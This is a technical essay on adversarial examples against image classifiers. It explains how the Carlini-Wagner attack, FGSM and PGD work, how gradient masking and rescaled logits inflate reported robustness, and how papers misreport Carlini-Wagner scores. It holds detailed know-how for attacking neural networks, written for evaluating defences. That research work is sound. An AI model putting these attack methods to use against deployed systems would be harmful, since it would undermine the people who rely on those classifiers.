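# Robustness to the Carlini-Wagner attack: larger class margins or gradient masking?

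## Adversarial attacks, three kinds of margin, and gradient masking

The Carlini-Wagner attack finds small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced it to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner hoped their attacks would become a benchmark for later defences, and researchers who propose a defence now often report their network's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Some report large gains. What changes in a model when a defence raises its accuracy under this attack?

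Two different effects could produce the same number in a results table. The defence may have moved the classes further apart, so that an attacker must alter an image more to change its label. Or the same alterations may still change the label, but the attack no longer finds them.

### Attackers, budgets and losses

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition for images, in which an altered image $x'$ is adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from a natural image $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that changes this small do not alter the image's true class.

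Most work on adversarial attacks measures the size of a perturbation with one of two distances. The $L_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common $L_\infty$ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Neither norm matches human perception closely. Carlini and colleagues call the whole setting "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

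A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks. Most of the defences discussed here are claimed to have white-box robustness.

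A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. For an image whose true class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $L(x,y) = -\log p_y$, which is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

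The cheapest way to do so is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$, up or down, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction that raises the loss. A linear model is the easiest place to see why such a crude step works. If the input has $n$ components and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the model's score by $\epsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though the $L_\infty$ budget stays the same. For logistic regression, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. The step increased one such model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

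Deep networks are only roughly linear near a given image, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

After each step of size $\alpha$, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly all alike. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. The similarity of the losses is the best reason to trust PGD, but they observed it in the networks they tested, and it may not hold for a defence that reshapes the loss surface.

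The same paper set out the standard form of adversarial training, in which PGD generates adversarial examples throughout training and the network learns to classify them correctly. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise the expected worst-case loss within the budget $\epsilon$, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\big]$.

### Input margin, logit margin, feature margin

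"Margin" has at least three meanings in this literature. The input margin is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the model's prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

$$d_{\text{logit}}(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Feature margin is a looser term, for the separation between classes inside a hidden layer. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give it a precise form for the last hidden layer. Write $h(x)$ for that layer's output, so that each logit is a linear function of it, $f_k(x) = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k$. The boundary between any two classes is then flat in feature space, and the distance from $h(x)$ to the nearest boundary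 has a closed form:

$$d_{\text{feat}}(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_q}$$

Here $L_q$ is the dual of the norm used to measure distance ($q=2$ for $L_2$, $q=1$ for $L_\infty$). If the vectors $w_k$ are all equally far apart, the feature margin and the logit margin differ only by a constant factor.

Only the input margin measures robustness directly. A correctly classified image is robust to every attack within budget $\epsilon$ exactly when its input margin exceeds $\epsilon$. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as the norm of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Robust accuracy, the figure in most results tables, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose input margin exceeds the budget. Ngnawé and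 colleagues checked this on real models. They estimated input margins with one attack, then compared the share of test images that were correctly classified with a margin above 8/255 to the robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

The logit and feature margins can grow without changing the input margin. Multiplying every $w_k$ and $b_k$ in the last layer by ten makes all logit margins ten times larger, but the highest logit is still the highest for every image, so no prediction or input margin changes. Multiplying the features $h(x)$ by ten and dividing the $w_k$ by ten makes the feature margin ten times larger and leaves the logits unchanged. Any argument from larger logit or feature margins to robustness has to rule out this kind of rescaling, so it needs a limit on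 how fast the features change as the image changes. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trains for a large feature margin while controlling the network's Lipschitz constant (the most its output can move per unit of change in the input), because the two together bound the input margin from below.

Researchers report the other margins mostly because they are easy to compute. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) points out that a single pass through the network gives the exact margin at the output, whereas computing the input margin of a deep network is intractable. In practice, researchers estimate the input margin by running an attack.

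### What a failed attack leaves open

Suppose an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.02 from the original. The input margin is then at most 0.02, but it may be far smaller, since a better attack might find a closer example. As Carlini and Wagner explained in their original paper, a proof can establish a lower bound on robustness, but an attack only gives an upper bound, which may be useless if the attack is weak. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, adds that security guarantees require a lower bound.

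Robust accuracy measured with any given attack can overstate the true value but never understate it. Running more attacks improves the estimate if one combines the results image by image. If one attack fools the model on half the test images and another fools it on the other half, each alone suggests 50% robust accuracy, but the true value is zero. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends counting an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it, though the resulting error rate is still only a lower bound on the worst case.

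An evaluator also can't rely on trying random perturbations. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Adversarial examples may be that rare among the perturbations within a budget, so an attack needs something to guide its search. The strongest attacks use the gradient.

A failed attack therefore has three possible explanations:

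- No adversarial example lies within the budget.
- Adversarial examples exist, but the gradients mislead the attack.
- The gradients are usable, but the evaluator ran the attack too weakly.

Only the first is robustness. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) sorts the other failures into loss-landscape failures, which come from the model and the chosen loss, and attack-optimisation failures, which come from how the attack was run. As an example of the second kind, two published defences were tested with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image on the attack's path even when an earlier one had already fooled the model, so some successes were counted as failures.

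The distinction between misleading gradients and a weak attack is not sharp. An attack can get stuck in a flat region of the loss where more steps won't help but a different loss function might. Pintor and colleagues classify this as a problem of attack optimisation, though the flat region depends on both the model and the loss. More than one explanation can also hold at once. A defence might slightly enlarge the input margin while badly damaging the gradients, in which case part of the measured gain is real.

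Sometimes we can rule out robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with a budget of 255/255. This budget lets an attacker turn any image into one from a different class, so robust accuracy must be 0%. Yet the network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack. The paper attributes the remaining accuracy to gradient masking, which arose when the attacks used the cross-entropy loss.

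### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Such a model stays vulnerable because an attacker can train a substitute that imitates it, compute adversarial examples on the substitute, and use them against the original model. In one experiment, a network was trained on adversarial examples of size 0.15. Attacking it directly at size 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time, while examples computed on a substitute succeeded 39% of the time. The direct attack did worse despite full access to the network's gradients, which suggests that those gradients pointed the wrong way. When the network was trained on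 examples of size 0.3 instead, both success rates fell to around 1%.

Goodfellow explains that a gradient can become useless because it is too small, too noisy or points in the wrong direction, and that the defender may not know this has happened. In his clearest example, a staircase function rounds each pixel up to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before passing the image to an ordinary, undefended network. Standard 8-bit images contain only such multiples, so the function leaves them unchanged, and every 8-bit adversarial example against the network still works. But the function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the image. A careless evaluator would then record that the attack never succeeds.

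Rescaling the logits can also cause masking, without any extra component. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma et al., 2018) shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals the gradient of a smoothed margin loss (roughly, the highest wrong logit minus the true one) multiplied by $1 - p_y$, the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes. For an image with a logit margin of 12 and one serious rival class, this factor is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$, which does not harm an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces the factor to about $10^{-52}$, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is zero. The rescaling makes the logit margin ten times larger and stops a cross-entropy attack from working, but it does not change the input margin.

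Something similar happened with defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced its apparent success to unusually large inputs to the softmax. They scaled those inputs down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and reached their target class on 96.4% of handwritten digits. The Carlini-Wagner attack itself avoids this problem by working on the logits directly, so high accuracy under it needs an explanation other than a saturated softmax.

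"Obfuscated gradients" is a later and narrower term than "gradient masking". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defined it as gradient masking in which the defence's design necessarily breaks the gradients, by shattering them, randomising them or making them vanish or explode. They contrasted this with networks whose gradients come to point the wrong way through training. The term is now used more broadly, and Pintor and colleagues, for example, include noisy gradients that result from training. The original distinction is still useful for defences that aim to separate classes through the training loss alone. If their gradients mislead an attack, the code may contain no rounding step or random layer that would reveal the problem.

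## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works and why it beats gradient-sign attacks

FGSM and PGD look for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead starts from the label the attacker wants and looks for the smallest change to the image that produces it. When the attack succeeds, the size of the change it finds is an upper bound on that image's input margin. Carlini and Wagner wrote versions for the $L_2$, $L_\infty$, and $L_0$ norms, where $L_0$ counts the changed pixels. The $L_2$ version is the best known and contains most of the ideas.

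### The $L_2$ attack, step by step

Suppose the attacker wants the network to put an image $x$ in a target class $t$. The ideal perturbation would solve

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Gradient descent can't handle the condition on the label, because the predicted label stays constant as the image changes and then jumps. The attack replaces that condition with a penalty that falls gradually as the target class catches up:

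$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the penalty is how far the target's logit falls below the highest other logit. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and its penalty is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, again with a floor at $-\kappa$. This difference is the logit margin, so the untargeted attack pushes the margin below zero while keeping the perturbation small.

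The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit before the penalty becomes flat. With $\kappa = 0$, this happens as soon as the image crosses into the target class. Only the distance term then has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search settles just past the boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, the target must lead by 20 logits, which requires a larger perturbation but makes the misclassification more confident. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero when they measured distances and raised it only to make examples that would also fool other networks.

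Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this with a change of variables, writing each pixel as $x'_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and searching over $w$, which can take any value. An attacker could instead clip the pixels after every step, but clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate using running averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent found equally good examples but took longer.

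That leaves the constant $c$, which sets how much distance the attack will accept in exchange for progress on the label. A linear model shows why no single value suits every image. Suppose the target trails by $m$ logits at the original image and the gap closes by $g$ logits per unit of distance in the best direction. The boundary is then at distance $d = m/g$. After a move of length $s$ the objective equals $s^2 + c(m - gs)$, which is lowest at $s = cg/2$. The attack gets as far as the boundary only if $cg/2 \geq m/g$, or

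$$c \geq \frac{2m}{g^2} = \frac{2d}{g}$$

With a smaller $c$, the attack fails because it stops before reaching the adversarial example that exists at distance $d$. Dividing all the logits by ten divides $g$ by ten but does not change $d$, so the attack then needs a $c$ ten times larger.

In a real network, a very large $c$ also does harm, because the first steps go toward changing the label, regardless of distance. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best $c$ for each MNIST image and reports values from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a 65,000-fold range. Adversarially trained models often needed a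 higher $c$, as expected if their logits change more slowly with the image.

The attack therefore searches for $c$ separately for each image, using a modified binary search that lowers $c$ after a success and raises it after a failure. In the original experiments, the search took 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target. Carlini and Wagner also suggested restarting from several random points near the image to avoid poor local minima. They rounded the final pixels to valid 8-bit values, which could spoil an adversarial example because the perturbations were so small. When that happened, they repaired the example by changing one pixel value at a time.

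### Seven candidate penalties

The logit gap was one of seven penalties that Carlini and Wagner compared. They tested each on 1,000 random MNIST instances. In the average case the target was a random wrong class, and in the worst case it was the wrong class that was hardest to reach. These are their results with the tanh change of variables:

| Penalty | Success, average case | Mean $L_2$ distance, average case | Success, worst case |
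|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

Cross-entropy succeeded every time, while three other penalties failed on about half the instances. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which calls cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven. The three penalties have low mean distances, but those means include only successful attacks, which were presumably the easier cases. Cross-entropy was the worst only among the four penalties that never failed, with distances about 25% longer than the logit gap's.

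The three unreliable penalties fail because they use the softmax probabilities directly. The derivative of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to its own logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is tiny at the start of the attack because $p_t$ is close to 0. The derivative of $\log p_t$ is $1-p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start.

Carlini and Wagner explain this a little differently. They blame a tiny starting gradient for cross-entropy's results too, and report that its average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large near the boundary. Such a small starting gradient is consistent with cross-entropy on the true class, but not on the target class. It is unclear from their printed formula which one they used, because minimising it as written would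 make the target less likely.

The choice between tanh and clipping mattered much less. With the logit gap as the penalty, clipping the pixels after each step gave a mean distance of 3.41, against 3.47 with tanh.

### Many steps, a different loss, and no budget

Unlike FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack takes many steps, uses the logit gap instead of cross-entropy, and minimises the distance from the original input. Published comparisons make it possible to estimate how much each difference contributes, though papers often credit the attack as a whole.

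On undefended networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack beats FGSM mostly because it takes many steps. In the 2017 version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner tried FGSM with every step length and recorded a failure only if none produced the target class. In the average case it still succeeded on only 42% of MNIST targets and 51% of CIFAR-10 targets. Iterative gradient sign, which takes many small FGSM steps and is close to PGD without a random start, reached 100% on both. Its mean $L_\infty$ distances were 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, against 0.16 and 0.013 for the $L_\infty$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, the iterative sign attack found closer examples, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a larger advantage on ImageNet, where it reached the least likely class at a mean distance of 0.01, against 0.03 for the iterative sign attack.

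Another reason for FGSM's low success rates is that it had to produce a particular wrong class. When Carlini and Wagner counted only the easiest wrong class, FGSM succeeded on 100% of MNIST images and 99% of CIFAR-10 images, though at distances more than 1.5 times those of their own attack. Most tests of defences are untargeted, so in those tests FGSM differs from stronger attacks mainly in the distance it needs.

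Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the effect of the loss by running PGD with identical settings and changing only the loss. On 43 models trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, with the best of their standard PGD settings, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. For models trained for $L_2$ robustness, the loss made little difference.

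That average combines modest gains against most defences with very large gains against a few. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on fifteen CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. Compared with cross-entropy, the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points on eleven models and did slightly worse on three. On the remaining model, from a defence called neural level sets, robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss.

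An attack with a fixed budget shows only whether each image can be made to fool the network within that budget, while a minimum-distance attack estimates the input margin. A minimum-distance attack doesn't need the other parts of Carlini and Wagner's method. Rony and colleagues built one that uses cross-entropy and has no constant $c$. It keeps the perturbation at a set length, which it shortens whenever the current image fools the network and lengthens whenever it doesn't. It also rescales every gradient to the same size, so a small gradient doesn't slow it down, although rescaling can't recover a gradient that the computer has already rounded to zero. The attack found examples at distances comparable to Carlini and Wagner's with about 100 times fewer iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it took under 10 minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

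### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits, $L = -f_y + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and differentiate with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x f_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (f_i - f_y)$$

The second form follows because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$. Each term pushes one wrong logit up relative to the true one, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. When $p_y$ nears 1, every weight nears zero and the whole gradient vanishes. With only two classes, the relation to the margin loss described in *MMA Training* holds exactly, without any smoothing:

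$$\nabla_x L = (1-p_1)\,\nabla_x(f_2 - f_1), \qquad \nabla_x \ell = \nabla_x(f_2 - f_1)$$

If the logits are 10 for the true class and 0 for the other, the factor $1-p_1$ is $1/(1+e^{10})$, or about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. This small size doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. With logits of 1000 and 0, the factor is about $5 \times 10^{-435}$, far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero and the attack doesn't change the image. In both cases, the margin loss has a derivative of $-1$ with respect to the true logit and $+1$ with respect to the other.

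Rounding can corrupt the gradient well before the logits reach 1000. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so once the logit margin exceeds roughly 17, the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. The term containing $\nabla_x f_y$ then becomes zero, while the much smaller $p_i$ can stay nonzero until the margin is around 100. In that range, the computed gradient accounts for raising the wrong logits but not for lowering the true one, so its sign can be wrong for many pixels.

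Yu and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss but first divided the logits by the gap between the largest two. On the neural level sets model, this lowered robust accuracy from 79.12% to 40.15%, almost exactly the figure under the margin loss, so 39 points of apparent robustness came from the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein had earlier seen the same effect on a model from that defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective.

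Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin loss's gradients too. In the full Carlini-Wagner attack, the binary search compensates for ordinary changes of scale by finding a different $c$.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was the first prominent defence to fail in this way. It uses a softmax with temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before computing probabilities. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, labels the training images with that network's probabilities, and trains a second network of the same architecture on those labels at the same temperature. The defender then deploys it at temperature 1. The softer labels were meant to keep the second network from fitting the training data too closely.

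Defensive distillation did well in early tests. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) attacked an ordinary MNIST network using FGSM with a budget of 0.3 and succeeded on 88.03% of images. On a network distilled at $T = 100$, they succeeded on fewer than 1.5%. An attack that altered a few influential pixels at a time had succeeded even less often in the original tests of the defence.

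The change of temperature at deployment explains much of this. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to give confident answers. At deployment the softmax no longer divides them. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. At that scale the softmax gives almost all images a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so attacks that differentiate through it get a gradient of zero.

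Vanishing gradients don't explain every failed attack. One version of the few-pixel attack also failed, even though it used the logits directly and the softmax could not have blocked it. Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to the way the attack chose pixels. It gave a change in the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted as much weight as a change in the leading class's logit, and the larger logits made this flaw worse. Their corrected attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and more often on the distilled one, so distillation had not made the network harder to fool in this way. Distillation also resisted FGSM, even when the logits were divided by $T$, which should restore the gradient. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

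Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network with a high $\kappa$ and tested them on a distilled one. Nearly all of the examples transferred at $\kappa = 40$, while $\kappa = 20$ was enough between two ordinary networks.

The new attacks succeeded every time in all three norms, which shows that the optimiser works. But an attack with no limit on distance should always succeed on any network, so the distances are better evidence about robustness. Some of these distances rose with distillation. In the average case, the mean $L_2$ distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say that the $L_2$ attack performed "slightly worse" on the distilled networks, which is fair for MNIST but understates the CIFAR-10 result.

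The published numbers fit two explanations: distillation may have enlarged the input margins on CIFAR-10 somewhat, or the attack may have found less efficient perturbations on the distilled network. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between temperature and mean distance ($-0.05$). This is strong evidence against the idea that high temperature creates robustness, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit from the soft labels themselves, because every network in that experiment was trained on them. Carlini and Wagner did not report the same experiment on CIFAR-10.

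The perturbations were tiny in both cases. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.60 changes each number by about 3 levels out of 255, compared with 1.5 levels for a distance of 0.33. But the mean distance rose from below 0.5, a common $L_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, to above it. A table giving only accuracy at that budget could therefore have shown a large gain for a defence that most researchers consider broken.

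### What a Carlini-Wagner score can mean

Papers use the name for at least four different procedures, and the same number means something different under each.

The original attack sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so its natural result is a distance. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) call the attack unbounded and report the mean $L_2$ distance. They used nine rounds of search over $c$, with 1,000 steps in each, and $\kappa = 0$. They tested classifiers that compare an image's features to those of a typical example of each class, and trained some of them to limit how fast the features change with the image. On MNIST this training raised the mean distance from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10 it improved results under PGD but left the mean distance at 0.194, so the gain there depends on the attack.

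A mean distance can still mislead. If half the images have an input margin of 0.1 and half have 2.0, the mean is 1.05, yet an attack with a budget of 0.5 fools the model on half of them. An evaluator can avoid this by recording each image's distance and calculating the share that exceeds the budget. That share is the robust accuracy within the budget, the second meaning of the score, and one run of the attack gives enough data to calculate it for any budget.

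The budget has to use the norm that the attack minimised. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of up to about 1.74. An $L_2$ attack may find a perturbation of $L_2$ length 0.3 that changes a few pixels by more than 8/255. Rejecting that example for exceeding the $L_\infty$ budget does not show that the image is robust, because the attack was not constrained to that budget.

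Some evaluations fix $c$ instead of searching for it. In the linear model above, if a defence makes the logits ten times smaller, the attack needs a $c$ ten times larger. An attack with a fixed $c$ may then fail even though no input margin has changed. High accuracy under a fixed $c$ is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluator also tried much larger values.

The most confusing practice is to run the attack without a perturbation budget and report the share of images it failed on as robust accuracy. An attacker with no limit can turn any image into one from a different class, as with the 255/255 budget in the ResNet-20 test, so when an unbounded attack fails, its optimiser has missed an adversarial example that exists.

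*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions during training, against the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack with nine rounds of 1,000 steps. It lists a budget for FGSM and PGD but none for Carlini-Wagner, yet it reports the Carlini-Wagner results as robust accuracy. Under that attack, the undefended networks kept 24% to 28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61% to 72% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But ten steps of PGD within 8/255 reduced the same networks to between 3% and 8% on CIFAR-10.

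One of the undefended SVHN networks classified 94.5% of clean images correctly, 25.8% after PGD, and 72.1% after the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD therefore found small adversarial perturbations for more than two thirds of the test images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on most of those images despite having no stated limit on perturbation size. Unless Meymani and Razavi-Far applied a limit they did not list, the 72.1% measures how often their optimiser failed.

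These scores also produce odd rankings. One adversarially trained network scored 20.7% on CIFAR-10, lower than its undefended counterpart at 27.8%. On SVHN the highest score went to a network with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Meymani and Razavi-Far conclude that smoothing is particularly suitable against this kind of attack, but they made the adversarial images against the unsmoothed network and then tested the smoothed version on them. With $\kappa = 0$ such images lie just past the unsmoothed network's boundary, where a little noise can undo the misclassification. Attacking the smoothed classifier directly would be a fairer test.

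In the fourth meaning, which many papers on adversarial training use, "C&W" is PGD with the margin loss and an ordinary $L_\infty$ budget. For example, *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 or 20 steps within 8/255. This version shares little with the original attack except the loss, since it does not search for $c$ or minimise distance. It does give a proper robust accuracy within a budget, and it pairs well with ordinary PGD because the two attacks differ mainly in the loss.

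Zhao and colleagues got an unexpected result from such a pair while developing a form of adversarial training that uses a single attack step per image. They varied how strongly the training discourages the most likely wrong class. As they raised this setting from zero to its maximum, clean accuracy rose from 81.50% to 82.98% and accuracy under PGD rose from 58.77% to 60.65%, but accuracy under the margin loss fell from 51.02% to 50.02%. They conclude that clean accuracy goes up with robustness to PGD but goes down as robustness to Carlini-Wagner increases.

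Their explanation is that cross-entropy moves an image away from its true class towards any wrong one, while the margin loss targets the single wrong class that is easiest to reach. Training that sharpens the class boundaries would make the first approach harder but might also make one particular class easier to reach. This is plausible, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. The fall is only one percentage point. Clean accuracy and accuracy under the margin loss have a correlation of about $-0.84$ across the eight values of this setting, but only about $-0.10$ across eight values of a second setting, which strengthens the correct label.

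Under 50 steps of PGD with cross-entropy loss, the new training method reached 59.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predecessor reached 55.41%. Under the margin loss, they reached 49.86% and 49.99%, and their accuracies under AutoAttack were also within 0.1 points of each other. An attack can only overstate robust accuracy, so the lower figures are the better estimates. The four-point gain under PGD consists of images that the cross-entropy attack failed to break.

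## The case that the gains come from larger margins

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that moves an image across a class boundary. If it needs larger perturbations on one network than on another, the obvious explanation is that the first network's boundaries lie further from the images.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) propose a margin-based defence in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that adversarial examples exist mainly because different classes lie close together in the network's feature space, so a tiny change to an image can move its features from one class into another. Cross-entropy training does not explicitly require a margin between classes. With a loss that gathers each class into a tight cluster and moves the clusters apart, an attacker should have to move an image's features further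 to change its class.

To make this case, a researcher has to show that the features separated and that the attack failed even though it was working properly. Most papers offer some evidence of both. They give less attention to the separate question of whether a larger distance between features means a larger distance between images.

### Measuring separation and compactness

Let $h(x)$ be a hidden layer's output and $\mu_k$ the mean of $h(x)$ over the images of class $k$. The average distance from an image's features to its own class centre measures compactness. The distance between two centres measures separation. Neither means much alone, since both grow when the features are rescaled. Their ratio removes the scale:

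$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|h(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\|_2}{\min_{j \neq k} \|\mu_j - \mu_k\|_2}$$

A lower ratio means tighter and better separated classes. But the ratio treats each class as a ball around its mean. If a class forms two distant clumps, its mean may lie in the empty space between them. Averaging also hides the few images that lie near another class, which an attacker can likely get misclassified first.

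The silhouette score avoids centres altogether. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be the mean distance from its features to those of the other images in its class, and let $b_i$ be the mean distance to the images of the nearest other class. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score runs from $-1$ to 1. An image with $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 4$ scores 0.75, and a negative score means the image lies closer to another class than to its own. Rescaling the features does not change the score. However, the score depends only on distances between images, not on the classifier, so an image can score well and still lie near the decision boundary.

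A histogram of logit margins takes the classifier into account and shows the low tail that an average would hide. Its weakness is that rescaling the logits stretches the whole histogram.

Many papers also include two-dimensional plots of the features. Some plots are made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together when it reduces many dimensions to two, but the gaps between clusters need not match the distances in the original space. Others come from a network trained with only two features in its last hidden layer. These plots are exact, but they show a different network from the one in the results table.

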